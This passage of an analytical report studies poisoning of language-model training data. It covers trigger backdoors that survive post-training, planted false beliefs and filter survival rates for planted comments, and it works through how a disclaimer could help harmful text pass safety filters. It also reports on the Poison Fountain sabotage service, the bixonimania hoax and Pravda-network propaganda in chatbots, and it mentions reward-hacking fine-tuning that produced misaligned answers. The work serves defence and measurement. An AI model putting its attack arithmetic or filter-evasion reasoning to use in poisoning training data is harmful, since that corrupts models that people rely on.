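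The attack was far weaker with less planted text. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, it succeeded on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than it took to produce gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiment. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the agents had gone through post-training, and the 1.4% comes from a single model. Still, the amount of text that works for one backdoor may not be enough for another.

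Post-training may be best at removing behaviour that it directly trains against, and refusal training teaches the opposite of the jailbreak backdoor. Souly and colleagues saw something similar when they trained their German-switching models to answer German questions in English. With 2,000 such examples, the backdoor in Pythia almost disappeared. But this was a small simulation aimed at one known behaviour, and a developer usually doesn't know what an attacker has planted.

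This explanation doesn't account for every result. The planted company preferences that Graf and colleagues studied weakened after general chat and safety training, more so in larger models, whereas the harmful-command backdoor became stronger with model size. A developer therefore can't predict whether one planted effect will survive from whether another did.

### When clean text dilutes an attack

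Some attackers, such as the people behind Poison Fountain, just want to make a model worse. For this kind of attack, the percentage of the training data that is poisoned does matter.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the training text was corrupted. They then compared how well each pair predicted clean text. The damage roughly followed a formula:

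Increase in perplexity ≈ C × (poisoned share)ᵃ

C and a are numbers fitted to the results, and both change with the model's size and how long it has trained. If a were 1, halving the poisoned share would halve the damage. Doing the same damage to a model with a training set 20 times as large would then take 20 times as much corrupted text. Halder and colleagues did not measure backdoors, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that a backdoor needs a nearly constant number of documents.

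Clean text can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for users called Michael. The lists contained no German. When they fine-tuned another copy of the model, Qwen3 8B, on these lists alone, it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, it gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

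The likely explanation is that the model couldn't tell from the poisoned lists alone whether German went with the name or with the task of writing numbers. The ordinary lists showed that the task didn't require German, which left the name. This worked well only when the clean examples resembled the poisoned ones, and unrelated instructions weakened the effect.

The attacker still needed a minimum amount of poisoned text. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on outdated bird names for Michael and current bird names for other users. With 600 outdated examples and 20,000 current ones, 77.3% of the model's answers to Michael sounded like they came from the 19th century. With only 100 outdated examples in a dataset of the same size, 7.7% did.

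Clarke and colleagues tested fine-tuning, and a web-scale training set already contains plenty of clean text for contrast, so their results don't show how much text an attack on pretraining would need. They do show a problem with testing suspicious documents by training a model on them alone. A batch that seems harmless in that test could create a backdoor once mixed with ordinary text.

### False claims compete with true ones

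If a trigger appears only in poisoned documents, every example of what follows it supports the attacker. Adding a billion ordinary pages doesn't change this, because none of them contains the trigger. A false claim about vaccines or the war in Ukraine, however, has to compete with every accurate page on the subject.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. A model that predicted its training data perfectly would give each possible answer the probability with which it followed the question in that data. If every relevant document answered the question once, then:

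P(false answer) = false documents ÷ (false documents + true documents)

Suppose 250 documents give the false answer and 50 give the true one. The model would assign the false answer a probability of 83%. If the developer then collected 20 times as much ordinary text, including 1,000 documents with the true answer, that probability would fall to 20%. The attacker would need 5,000 documents to raise it to 83% again. With a unique trigger, there are no competing documents, so once the model had learned the planted response, its probability would be 100% with either amount of ordinary text.

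Real models generalise from related facts as well as counting documents, and the wording of a question affects which documents are relevant. But the calculation still shows why a document count from a trigger experiment can't be applied to a belief. Whether a model adopts a belief probably depends on the amount of planted text relative to accurate text on the same subject. An attack may therefore need few documents to plant an obscure claim that no reputable outlet has covered, but a huge number to plant one about a famous event.

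The belief attack by Zhang and colleagues is consistent with this but doesn't settle it. They planted 50 product preferences and 50 factual errors. If these shared the 100 million poisoned tokens equally, each had about a million, more than twice what the whole gibberish attack needed in the later experiment. The researchers didn't try less text, which might also have worked. They also measured success by whether the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative, which is an easier test than getting a chatbot to volunteer the claim.

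Alber and colleagues (2025) tested an attack using medical misinformation, a subject on which there is also plenty of accurate text. They simulated the attack on The Pile, a public training set, according to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the team works. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the researchers say they replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation. The replacement text came from 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%.

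The increase is modest but worrying for so little text on such a widely covered subject. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that describes the experiment, notes that performance on ordinary language benchmarks did not change, so standard tests would have missed the increase. The result suggests that accurate text weakens the effect of planted misinformation without fully cancelling it. It doesn't show that 2,000 articles could make a model reliably assert a chosen falsehood, because a small rise in harmful answers across a subject is much easier to achieve.

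The table puts the amounts side by side.

| Experiment | Planted effect | Planted tokens | Share of data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 420,000 | 0.00016% for the largest model | Worked at every size, before post-training |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 1 million | 0.001% | Survived post-training |
| Zhang and colleagues | Preferences and factual errors | 100 million | 0.1% | Survived post-training |
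| Alber and colleagues | Vaccine misinformation | 1 million | 0.001% | 4.8% more harmful content |
| Hu and colleagues | Harmful command after a rare trigger | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% of prompts, after post-training |
| Hu and colleagues | Harmful command after a natural trigger | 100 million | 0.1% | 92.7% of prompts for the largest model, after post-training |

### Instructions have many parts

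Dangerous instructions face less competition than propaganda, since few pages contradict a correct procedure. But they are harder to learn than gibberish. A model can produce gibberish once it has learned to follow a trigger with random text, and any random text will do. To reproduce a procedure, it has to recall particular substances, quantities and steps, and one mistake may make the whole procedure useless.

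Suppose a procedure has 20 essential details and the model recalls each one correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 20 right is:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

At 99% accuracy per detail, the chance is about 82%. An attacker may therefore need many more documents to take a model from knowing roughly what the procedure involves to being able to recite it. The number would also depend on how much related science the model already knows, because a model with a good knowledge of biology could fill in some gaps or notice an error.

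The biology blocklist that O'Brien and colleagues built offers some indirect evidence. Its measured miss rate was about 2%, so 250 documents on dangerous biology would get through if a training set contained 12,500 of them, and a set of 500 billion tokens could easily contain that many. The models trained on the filtered data still scored close to chance with the answers hidden, so a few hundred missed documents probably don't restore a whole field of knowledge.

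However, the missed documents presumably covered many different topics. An attacker could publish hundreds of versions of a single procedure, so the model would train on the same details repeatedly. None of these experiments measured how many documents it would take for a model to learn those details. A developer could find out by planting different numbers of copies of an invented recipe in the training data and checking how many of its details the model recalls.

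### What a disclaimer would change

The poisoned documents in the experiments by Souly et al. and Zhang et al. carried no disclaimers and did not have to pass a filter. The results therefore give a rough upper limit on the threat, but they do not show that harmful text with a disclaimer would have the same effect.

If a disclaimer prevents part of the learning, the attacker needs more documents. Assuming that each document's effect shrinks by the same proportion and that the effects simply add up:

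Documents needed with a disclaimer = documents needed without one ÷ (1 − protection)

A disclaimer that prevented 25% of the learning would raise a requirement of 250 documents to about 333. One that prevented 90% would raise it to 2,500, and one that prevented all of it would make the attack impossible at any volume. For plausible false claims, the fine-tuning experiments by Slocum and colleagues suggest that disclaimers may prevent almost none of the learning, though pretraining could differ.

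Clean text might also make a disclaimer more likely to act as a trigger, as it did with the name Michael. Clarke and colleagues found a similar effect with an inoculation prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on answers that cheated to satisfy a marking rule, each with a prompt saying that the only goal was to pass the grading script. When all the training examples were like this, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, about as often as before training. When 80% of the examples were instead ordinary answers with an ordinary prompt, the rate rose to 15.7%. With the ordinary prompt, the model behaved no worse than before.

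A web disclaimer may have a weaker effect because honest pages use similar wording, which reduces the contrast between them and an attacker's pages. A long, distinctive notice that appeared only on the attacker's pages would provide more contrast. To check for this, a developer should mix the test documents with ordinary text on the same subject before training.

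## Estimating how much hostile text gets through

An attacker who needs 250 documents in a training set has to publish more than 250, because crawlers miss some pages and filters remove others. If each document has a 10% chance of being included, the attacker would need to publish about 2,500, or about 250,000 if the chance is 0.1%.

Graf and colleagues estimated this probability for comments that an attacker leaves on other people's websites. The attacker doesn't need to own a popular site and can use software to post comments on thousands of unrelated sites, so a developer can't stop them by blocking one address.

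### Three probabilities

The method, called HalfLife, estimates three probabilities and multiplies them. The researchers took archived pages from Common Crawl and replaced existing comments with planted ones, which averaged 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the text extraction software and filters behind Dolma 3. They posted nothing on real websites, because that could have harmed the sites' users.

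| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page accepts comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes the filters | 5.5% |

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

This is the probability for each crawled page the attacker tries, including the large majority that don't accept comments. The paper's introduction gives it as 0.15%. A comment that appears on a page has a much higher chance of getting through, about 4% (0.719 × 0.055).

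The filtering figure combines three steps. Rules on things like length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filters kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained. Removing duplicates made no difference.

The planted comments seem to have caused few of these losses. Pages passed the filters 7.2% of the time with their original comments and 5.5% of the time with planted ones, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. When they had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, survival did not rise significantly. This is probably because the filters score the whole page, so a few dozen words hardly affect the result. One page passed every stage with a planted comment saying that gravity does not exist in Australia.

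A disclaimer in a comment would probably make little difference either, because whether the page passes the filter depends mostly on an article that someone else wrote. It could matter more on the attacker's own site, where a page might contain only the disclaimer and the payload.

The 3.4% is probably too high, because it includes pages that display comments but don't let just anyone post one. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, at most 23% had a form that accepted comments without an account. Some of those sites may also block automated posting in ways that can't be seen in the page's code. If the attacker could use only forms that don't require an account, the probability for each page tried would fall from 0.13% to about 0.03%.

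### From comments to 250 documents

At 0.13%, getting 250 poisoned pages into the training set would take about 190,000 attempts:

250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 190,000

Graf and colleagues consider it feasible to attempt automated comments on 100,000 to 1 million pages. Most of those pages would not take comments. If each comment had a 4% chance of getting through, the attacker would need to post only about 6,300. Using only open forms would require searching more pages, but not posting more comments.

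That number is worryingly small, but 250 short comments contain far less text than the 250 documents that produced gibberish in the earlier experiment. Those documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. A comment of 37.5 words has about 50 tokens, so 250 comments would supply about 12,500. If the amount of text matters more than the number of documents, the attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the finished training set, and would have to post about 210,000.

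Graf and colleagues also point out that 0.13% exceeds Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison is a little misleading, because to reach 0.13% an attacker would have to comment on every page in the crawl that allows it. That would be about 8.6 billion pages, counting repeated captures, out of the 252.6 billion documents that the Allen Institute started with. The 0.13% figure shows how much of the web is exposed, not how much an attacker could realistically poison.

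### Why advertisements failed

Anyone with money can also put text on other people's pages by buying advertisements. The researchers examined over a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. Common Crawl saves a page's code without running the scripts that fetch the advertisements, so 92.9% of the slots were empty placeholders.

Some crawlers do run those scripts, so the researchers visited 10,000 pages with one that did. Most slots now filled, but 75.9% of them held the advertisement in a separate embedded page, whose text does not become part of the main page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, all of it Google's own topic suggestions and stray pieces of code rather than text from advertisers.

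The chance that the crawler captured the advertisement was therefore about zero, so the whole product is about zero, whether or not a disclaimer would have helped the advertisement pass the filters.

### What the planted text did to models

Comments that reach the training set may still have little influence on the model. In Graf and colleagues' experiment on company preferences, post-training cut the effect on the largest model from 19.0 points to 2.6 when planted text made up 0.1% of tokens.

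Post-training removed more of the effect from larger models. The smallest, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of it, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The test used only 20 unseen questions for each of three pairs of companies, so the remaining 2.6 points may be mostly noise.

That result came from planted text formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. The researchers also tried the same comparisons as plain prose. The prose shifted the largest base model almost as much, by 18.2 points, but after post-training the effect was −0.3 points, effectively zero. The version that looked most like an ordinary comment therefore had the least effect on the finished model, at least at that size.

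The training experiments also used far more planted text than comments could easily supply. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so a planted share of 0.1% was 52 million tokens, or roughly a million comments. If each comment had a 4% chance of getting through, the attacker would have to post about 26 million.

A much smaller share, 0.001%, still moved the largest base model by 11.2 points. To reach that share, the attacker would need to post about 260,000 comments for this model, or about 76 million for a training set of 15 trillion tokens. If belief manipulation depends on the planted text's share of the data, comments are a much less practical way to do it than the figure of 6,300 suggests.

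### What rewriting keeps

Text that passes the filters may still be rewritten before training, since developers increasingly use language models to make web text clearer or more useful. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes such synthetic text as a standard part of training and notes that the Nemotron-CC team rephrased two trillion tokens.

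Graf and colleagues tested whether planted text would survive rephrasing. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite poisoned pages one paragraph at a time, then checked what was left.

| Planted text | What had to survive | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repetition of the user's instructions | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
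| Harmful answer after a trigger | The content of the answer | 70.0% |
| Claim that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed most of the strange strings that a backdoor needs but kept about two-thirds of the claims and harmful answers, so it offers less protection against the payloads that someone would hide behind a disclaimer. However, the harmful answers came from exchanges in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies. The test also checked only whether an answer's content remained, so it doesn't show whether every quantity and step in a technical procedure would survive.

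None of the planted text had a disclaimer, so we can't tell from it whether rewriting would keep one. Developers' instructions to their rewriting models suggest that it might not. In one of the prompts that Niklaus and colleagues reproduce, the instructions are to disregard content without useful facts and to add no notes or comments. A model following that prompt could reasonably drop a satire notice. Another prompt is for a step-by-step tutorial that preserves all essential information, and a model might or might not consider a safety warning essential.

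There is better evidence about hedges, words such as "may" and "suggests" that make a claim less certain. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five language models to rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. The models changed the degree of certainty in 30% to 49% of cases on average, and most were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. One model had made 20% of the medical sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

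Unlike a hedge, a disclaimer is usually a separate sentence. This might make it harder for the rewriting model to miss, or easier to leave out without changing the rest of the text.

The choice of rewriting model could matter a lot. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports a test on 1,000 documents in which an ordinary small model reformatted only 34.8% faithfully, compared with 96.1% for a version trained to be faithful. Developers have a reason to use small models, since Niklaus and colleagues found that going above about 1 billion parameters usually brought little or no further benefit.

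If rewriting removed disclaimers, it would help the attacker, because text could pass a filter as a warning or satire and then reach the model as a plain statement. Niklaus and colleagues also found that rewritten low-quality pages could be useful when mixed with good web text. A developer who rewrites pages that the quality filter would otherwise reject gives hostile text another way into the training data.

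### Sabotaged text from Poison Fountain

Graf and colleagues wrote their own planted text, but Poison Fountain produces sabotaged text for real AI crawlers. Its members work for major US AI companies, according to a source cited by Futurism. Participating website owners forward crawlers' requests to the service, which generates new text or code each time.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* reports on 2,000 responses collected in August 2026. A sample of 322 were checked by hand for false facts, broken logic, and invented or misused programming functions. At least one of these defects appeared in 66.5% of the code samples and 69.6% of the text samples. For example, one otherwise normal sports report mentioned a baseball team called the Fort Worth Astros.

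The researchers then ran the code through the filters for StarCoder2, a code model. The filters kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. Of the audited code that passed, 65.2% was defective, almost the same share as before filtering. The test assumes that someone uploads the code to public repositories, because StarCoder2's training data came from those repositories, not web pages.

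The results for text varied much more:

| Text | DCLM | FineWeb | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 0.1% | 13.0% | 50.8% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 0.2% | 8.7% | 15.3% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.2% | 0.3% | 55.3% |

Among ordinary pages that passed the language check, 33.2% survived FineWeb's pipeline and 46.8% survived C4's. Poison Fountain's sabotaged text survived FineWeb's pipeline less often than these pages and C4's about as often. It survived both more often than ordinary pages overall, mainly because only 28.1% of the ordinary pages were in English.

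When the pipelines did remove Poison Fountain text, the errors in it had little to do with the removal. Most of the text imitates technical documentation, and the pipelines also removed much of the genuine documentation. DCLM's quality classifier would have accepted much of the sabotaged text, but earlier rules removed most of it because of its format. In further tests, changing a page's formatting greatly raised or lowered its chance of passing the filters, and the effects differed between pipelines.

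Survival rates differ by a factor of about 500 across the three pipelines, so a developer can't assume that the 0.13% rate Graf and colleagues estimated for one pipeline applies to another.

Language models could not reliably replace checking the samples by hand. The researchers gave six models the same written criteria as the human annotators. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the humans' agreement with one another was 0.92. The models were worst at finding errors that required reading the whole document. Stronger models might do better but would cost more.

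### What reached the archive

The researchers also searched Common Crawl for the output of sabotage tools. In the six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, they found 564 distinct documents from three sites that Reddit users had disclosed.

Only 14 came from Poison Fountain. The other 550 came from two crawler traps, which generate endless linked pages to waste a crawler's time. Their text is mostly nonsense assembled from fragments of real writing, so it is poor evidence of how much persuasive propaganda gets through.

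One trap page had also reached FineWeb, a dataset that developers can download and train on. The researchers searched the parts of FineWeb built from two 2025 crawls, which had captured 36 pages from that trap. In their simulation, FineWeb's filters kept 3.0% of such pages, so they would expect to find about one of the 36. A single page is weak evidence, but it suggests that such simulations can give realistic estimates.

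The count of 564 documents is a minimum, because other sites that pass crawlers to Poison Fountain serve its output under their own addresses. The service also generates new text for each request. The researchers found that none of the defects they confirmed appeared twice in their collection, so searching the web for known errors would not reveal where else the text had gone. They also found 4,353 documents on two sites run by the developer of another trap, but left them out of the total because no Reddit post had disclosed those sites. They did not train any models on the output, so its effect on a model is unknown.

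### Form and truth

These filters score a document on its form, not its truth. Code with broken logic passes if it looks like code, and a page with an absurd comment passes if the page as a whole looks acceptable. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) provides independent evidence that classifiers meant to measure educational value also reward style.

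Text from propaganda outlets can pass filters without any disguise. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb for pages from state-owned or state-influenced outlets. The English part alone contained 8.26 million pages from Russian outlets, all of which the researchers classed as state-controlled. These pages had already passed FineWeb's filters. Many presumably contain accurate news or harmless entertainment, so this is not a count of false documents.

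State media from all countries made up well under 1% of FineWeb's English pages. Within that share, the proportion from state-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the recent part of the rise to independent publishers blocking crawlers. Training data can therefore become more favourable to propagandists when sites change whether they allow crawling, even if no filter fails.

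FineWeb also removes duplicates only within each crawl, so an article that stays online can enter the dataset several times. Removing repeats across the whole collection would cut the researchers' total for all countries and languages from 118 million articles to 58 million. A planted comment could be repeated in the same way if nobody deletes it.

A propagandist who can write fluent articles may therefore not need a disclaimer to get them past a quality filter. Adding one could be a mistake, because it might weaken what the model learns and would do little to help the articles pass. The fake fact-check is an exception, since its label supports the propaganda.

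### Why safety filters are different

This conclusion doesn't extend to safety filters. Neither HalfLife nor the pipelines that Poison Fountain's output went through include a filter like the one O'Brien and colleagues built to remove dangerous biology. Such a filter screens for the payload's subject, so a well-written page about growing a virus could pass every quality check and still fail the safety check. A disclaimer could help that page get through if it makes the filter treat the page as a responsible discussion.

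The closest thing to a safety filter in *Anti-AI in the Wild* is C4's list of blocked words. It rejected about half of one set of computer-generated pages because they discussed sexual selection, a subject which came from nineteenth-century scientific writing. A word list is a crude way to judge a page's subject, but adding a disclaimer can't get the page past it.

A disclaimer also does little against filters that consider a page's source or topic, because it changes neither. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a pipeline that excludes blacklisted websites and filters Russian-language text by topic, because Russian law suppresses opposing views on some subjects. Disclaimers are more likely to get text past safety filters that consider context, such as a language model whose instructions exempt educational text.

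### Adding a disclaimer to the estimate

To include disclaimers in a HalfLife estimate, a developer can add the safety filter as a fourth stage and measure every stage with and without the disclaimer:

P(included) = P(placed) × P(extracted) × P(passes quality filters) × P(passes safety filter)

Each probability is for text that passed the stage before. The benefit to the attacker is then:

Gain = P(included with disclaimer) ÷ P(included without disclaimer)

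Suppose a harmful page has a 0.13% chance of passing the first three stages, with or without a disclaimer, and the safety filter misses 10% of harmful pages without a disclaimer and 20% with one. The disclaimer raises the inclusion probability from 0.013% to 0.026%, a gain of 2. To get 250 documents into the training set, the attacker would have to try about 960,000 pages instead of 1.9 million.

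But the model might learn less from each document with a disclaimer. If the effects of the documents simply add up, the attacker's net advantage is:

Net advantage = gain × (1 − protection)

Protection is the share of learning that the disclaimer prevents. If a disclaimer doubles the amount of hostile text that gets through and provides 25% protection, the attacker's net advantage is 2 × 0.75, or 1.5. At 50% protection it is 1, so the attacker gains nothing. In a pipeline without a safety filter, the disclaimer may barely increase the amount that gets through, and 25% protection would then leave the attacker worse off, at about 0.75.

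Extraction and rewriting complicate this, because they may remove the disclaimer and keep the payload. The developer should therefore count documents that keep both separately from those that keep only the payload, and apply the protection only to the first group. If half the documents in the example lost their disclaimers after passing the safety filter, the net advantage would rise to:

2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 1.75

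The developer can measure all this on archived pages without posting anything online. For false claims, the payload can be an invented fact. Testing a safety filter requires text that the filter is meant to remove, and the developer should keep that text private. As in the filter audit, the developer should use the same archived pages to compare the payload alone, the payload with a disclaimer, and the payload with unrelated text.

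The test has to start with many pages because few reach the safety filter. At the 4% rate that Graf and colleagues found, only about 40 of 1,000 planted comments would get that far. The developer would need roughly 25,000 comments for each version to have about 1,000 to put through the filter.

Comments and whole pages also need separate estimates. In a comment, the surrounding article may hide the payload from the filter with or without a disclaimer. On the attacker's own site, the attacker can always place the text, so the first probability becomes the chance that a crawler visits the page. The 3.4% for comments doesn't measure that chance, and the 5.5% for filtering would have to be measured again on pages that contain only the attacker's text.

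## Checking the risk against real cases

In spring 2024, a Swedish research team published false medical claims with a disclaimer, and several chatbots repeated the claims as fact. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to see whether chatbots would filter out misinformation. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts on Medium and two papers on a preprint server, where scientists post studies before peer review.

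### The disclaimer in the fake papers

The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024), went online on 26 April 2024. The disease and the listed authors are fictional, and the lead author's name roughly means "lying loser". The abstract resembles that of a minor medical study. It says that blue light may cause the condition, that about 1 person in 90,000 has it, and that software can detect it with 92% accuracy. The disclaimer comes much later, in the results, where a sentence about the impressive accuracy also says that "this entire paper is made up". The conclusion also mentions the disease's "fictional nature".

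The second paper, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), followed on 6 May. It never says outright that the whole study is false. Readers must infer this from clues such as the "made-up individuals" who took part and the funding from the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation". Other clues require a little knowledge. The "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red, and the skin types include Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI.

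A careful reader would spot the joke in either paper, but a simple quality classifier would probably classify both as fluent medical prose. The first paper's disclaimer also comes too late to affect how a model learns the abstract.

### Why search explains the early answers

Smithsonian magazine reports that in April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some of these answers followed questions that named bixonimania, while others followed questions about eyelid discolouration from blue light. In *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, Tangermann adds the AI search engine Perplexity to the list.

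The chatbots most likely searched the web and found the team's pages. The dates make training a very unlikely explanation. Developers usually need months to collect and filter data, then train, post-train and test a model, so the models available in April 2024 almost certainly finished pretraining before the papers existed. Guesswork is also unlikely. A chatbot that doesn't recognise a word may invent a meaning for it, but it would hardly come up with the word "bixonimania" when a user had mentioned only eyelids and blue light.

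The dates also suggest that some chatbots may never have seen the disclaimer. The first paper was online for only the last five days of April, and the second didn't appear until May. The blog posts had been up since March, so some of the April answers may have come from them. Even if a chatbot found the first paper, a search tool may have shown it only the abstract, which has no disclaimer. This weakens the case as evidence that chatbots read a disclaimer and ignored it.

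The April answers therefore provide no evidence for any of the four conditions for an attack on training (collection, filtering, learning and surviving post-training). At most, they show that search engines find new pages quickly, so a training crawler would plausibly find them too.

Later answers are harder to interpret. In early 2026, ChatGPT described bixonimania to Nature as "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but a few days later it described the disease as real, according to Tangermann. Nearly two years had passed by then, so the papers could have met all four conditions. Search could also explain both answers, since it may have returned different results each time. Someone would have had to ask with search turned off to separate the two explanations.

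It is probably too late to run a clean version of that test on new models. Nature published its account in April 2026, several chatbots then began giving corrected answers, and the web now has many pages explaining the hoax. The preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* on 10 April because of its "fabricated and non-authentic content".

### How a claim loses its disclaimer

Some scientists also cited the fake papers as genuine research. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) examined 250 patients in India with dark circles around their eyes. They published the study, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, in the peer-reviewed journal Cureus on 27 November 2024. In one sentence of the discussion, they describe bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition, linked to blue light, and say that further research is underway.

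Cureus retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, after Nature asked about it. The retraction notice, which Tangermann quotes, mentions three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease". For the 16 months before the retraction, a crawler could have collected the claim from a medical journal with no disclaimer attached.

For training data, this is more worrying than the chatbots' answers. Three doctors left out the disclaimer, which text extraction or rewriting software might also remove by accident, and their paper gave the claim a more respectable source. A quality filter would have had little reason to reject the paper. Until the hoax became widely known, few pages contradicted the claim, so a model might have needed relatively few documents to learn it. Still, the paper contains only one sentence about bixonimania, and nobody has shown that any model learned the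 claim from it. The case shows how a payload can lose its disclaimer before it is collected, which is part of the first condition.

Satire can lose its label in the same way. In May 2024, an AI Overview, the summary that Google shows above its search results, included the claim that geologists recommend eating at least one small rock a day. The advice came from The Onion, an American satirical newspaper, and a geological software company had reposted the article on its own site. The Onion doesn't mark each article as satire, so the only label was the newspaper's name, which Google's summary omitted. Google later explained that hardly anyone had written seriously about eating rocks, so its search had little else to find.

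The AI Overview had looked up the page, so this is another case of retrieval and supports none of the four conditions. It does show that coming from a well-known satirical source is not a sufficient disclaimer once someone copies the text elsewhere. A blocklist or filter that recognised The Onion's web address would have missed the copy.

A satirical claim can enter the scientific literature without any AI involved. The Scientist's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report* describes a case report in the journal *Medicine* about a man whose heart was supposedly in his abdomen. The report plagiarised an April Fools' paper from 2015. *Medicine* retracted it in August 2025, along with five other papers that shared authors with it. As with bixonimania, a developer who collected the journal version would have received the false claim with no sign that it was a joke.

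### The dispute over the Pravda network

State propaganda provides many more cases, but most of it has no disclaimer, so it can show whether large-scale publishing affects chatbots but not whether a disclaimer helps harmful text get past filters.

NewsGuard's March 2025 figure of 33% for answers that repeated the Pravda network's claims came from testing ten chatbots with 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025, according to The Decoder. The Decoder adds that one Pravda site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) notes that another group, the American Sunlight Project, had warned a month earlier that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people. Publishing millions of articles that almost nobody reads does suggest some purpose other than persuading readers, but it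 isn't evidence that the network has achieved that purpose.

Alyukov and colleagues make three criticisms of the NewsGuard report. It did not include all the prompts or the rules for classifying answers. Its prompts were obscure and designed to get around safety filters. It also counted some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. If they are right about the miscounting, the 33% is too high. The choice of prompts is a less serious problem, because a test of whether chatbots can repeat propaganda has to include questions on which they might do so, but it makes the 33% weak evidence of how often ordinary users see propaganda.

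The researchers' own test used 13 prompts and found support for false claims in only 5% of answers. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites, and three concerned broad claims that reputable outlets had already debunked. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites, 14 were responses to NewsGuard's prompts, 20 to the prompts matching obscure stories, and none to the prompts about broad claims.

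Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers, compared with 3.8% for Copilot and Grok in the Swiss half of the test. Yet Copilot gave nearly all the answers that cited Pravda, so a chatbot can cite the network more often than another while supporting fewer false claims. Only four of the 34 answers that cited Pravda used the link to support a false claim. Of the other 30, about a third presented Pravda as one side of conflicting reports, and only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

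Some of the gap between 33% and 5% probably comes from the choice of chatbots, since NewsGuard tested six more, and some from the different prompts and counting rules. The two figures therefore can't show that chatbots improved between March and April 2025.

Data voids and manipulation overlap more than Alyukov and colleagues imply when they conclude that their results reflect data voids rather than manipulation. A propagandist who publishes false stories on a subject nobody has covered, so that chatbots will find them, is manipulating the chatbots through a data void. The researchers acknowledge that people can create such voids on purpose. Maristany de las Casas (2025) notes in *Talking points* that earlier research suggests hostile states may target data voids. Lawfare distinguishes deliberate attempts to corrupt chatbots from false stories that reach them because so many fringe sites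 have repeated those stories, though the resulting answers may look the same to a user.

The data-void explanation weakens the case that Pravda got into the models through training. If search alone can produce the answers, those answers aren't evidence for any of the four conditions.

Later NewsGuard audits have the same limitation. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the rate of false answers doubled between August 2024 and August 2025. During that year, developers gave chatbots access to the web and made them less likely to refuse questions. Either change could raise the rate even if the models had learned nothing different during pretraining. The French company Mistral's rate stayed at 37%, however, according to Euronews (2025). Mistral attributed problems that a French newspaper had found to differences between assistants with and without web search.

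In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims in more than 28% of answers, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Their citations sometimes show where the claims came from. NewsGuard found that when someone asked in Mandarin how many Taiwanese people had signed a petition to impeach their president, DeepSeek cited a May 2026 article from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Copilot answered the same question by citing a December 2025 article from AmigoNews, which belongs to a network of 13 fake news sites. Because the articles were so recent, these answers very likely came from search.

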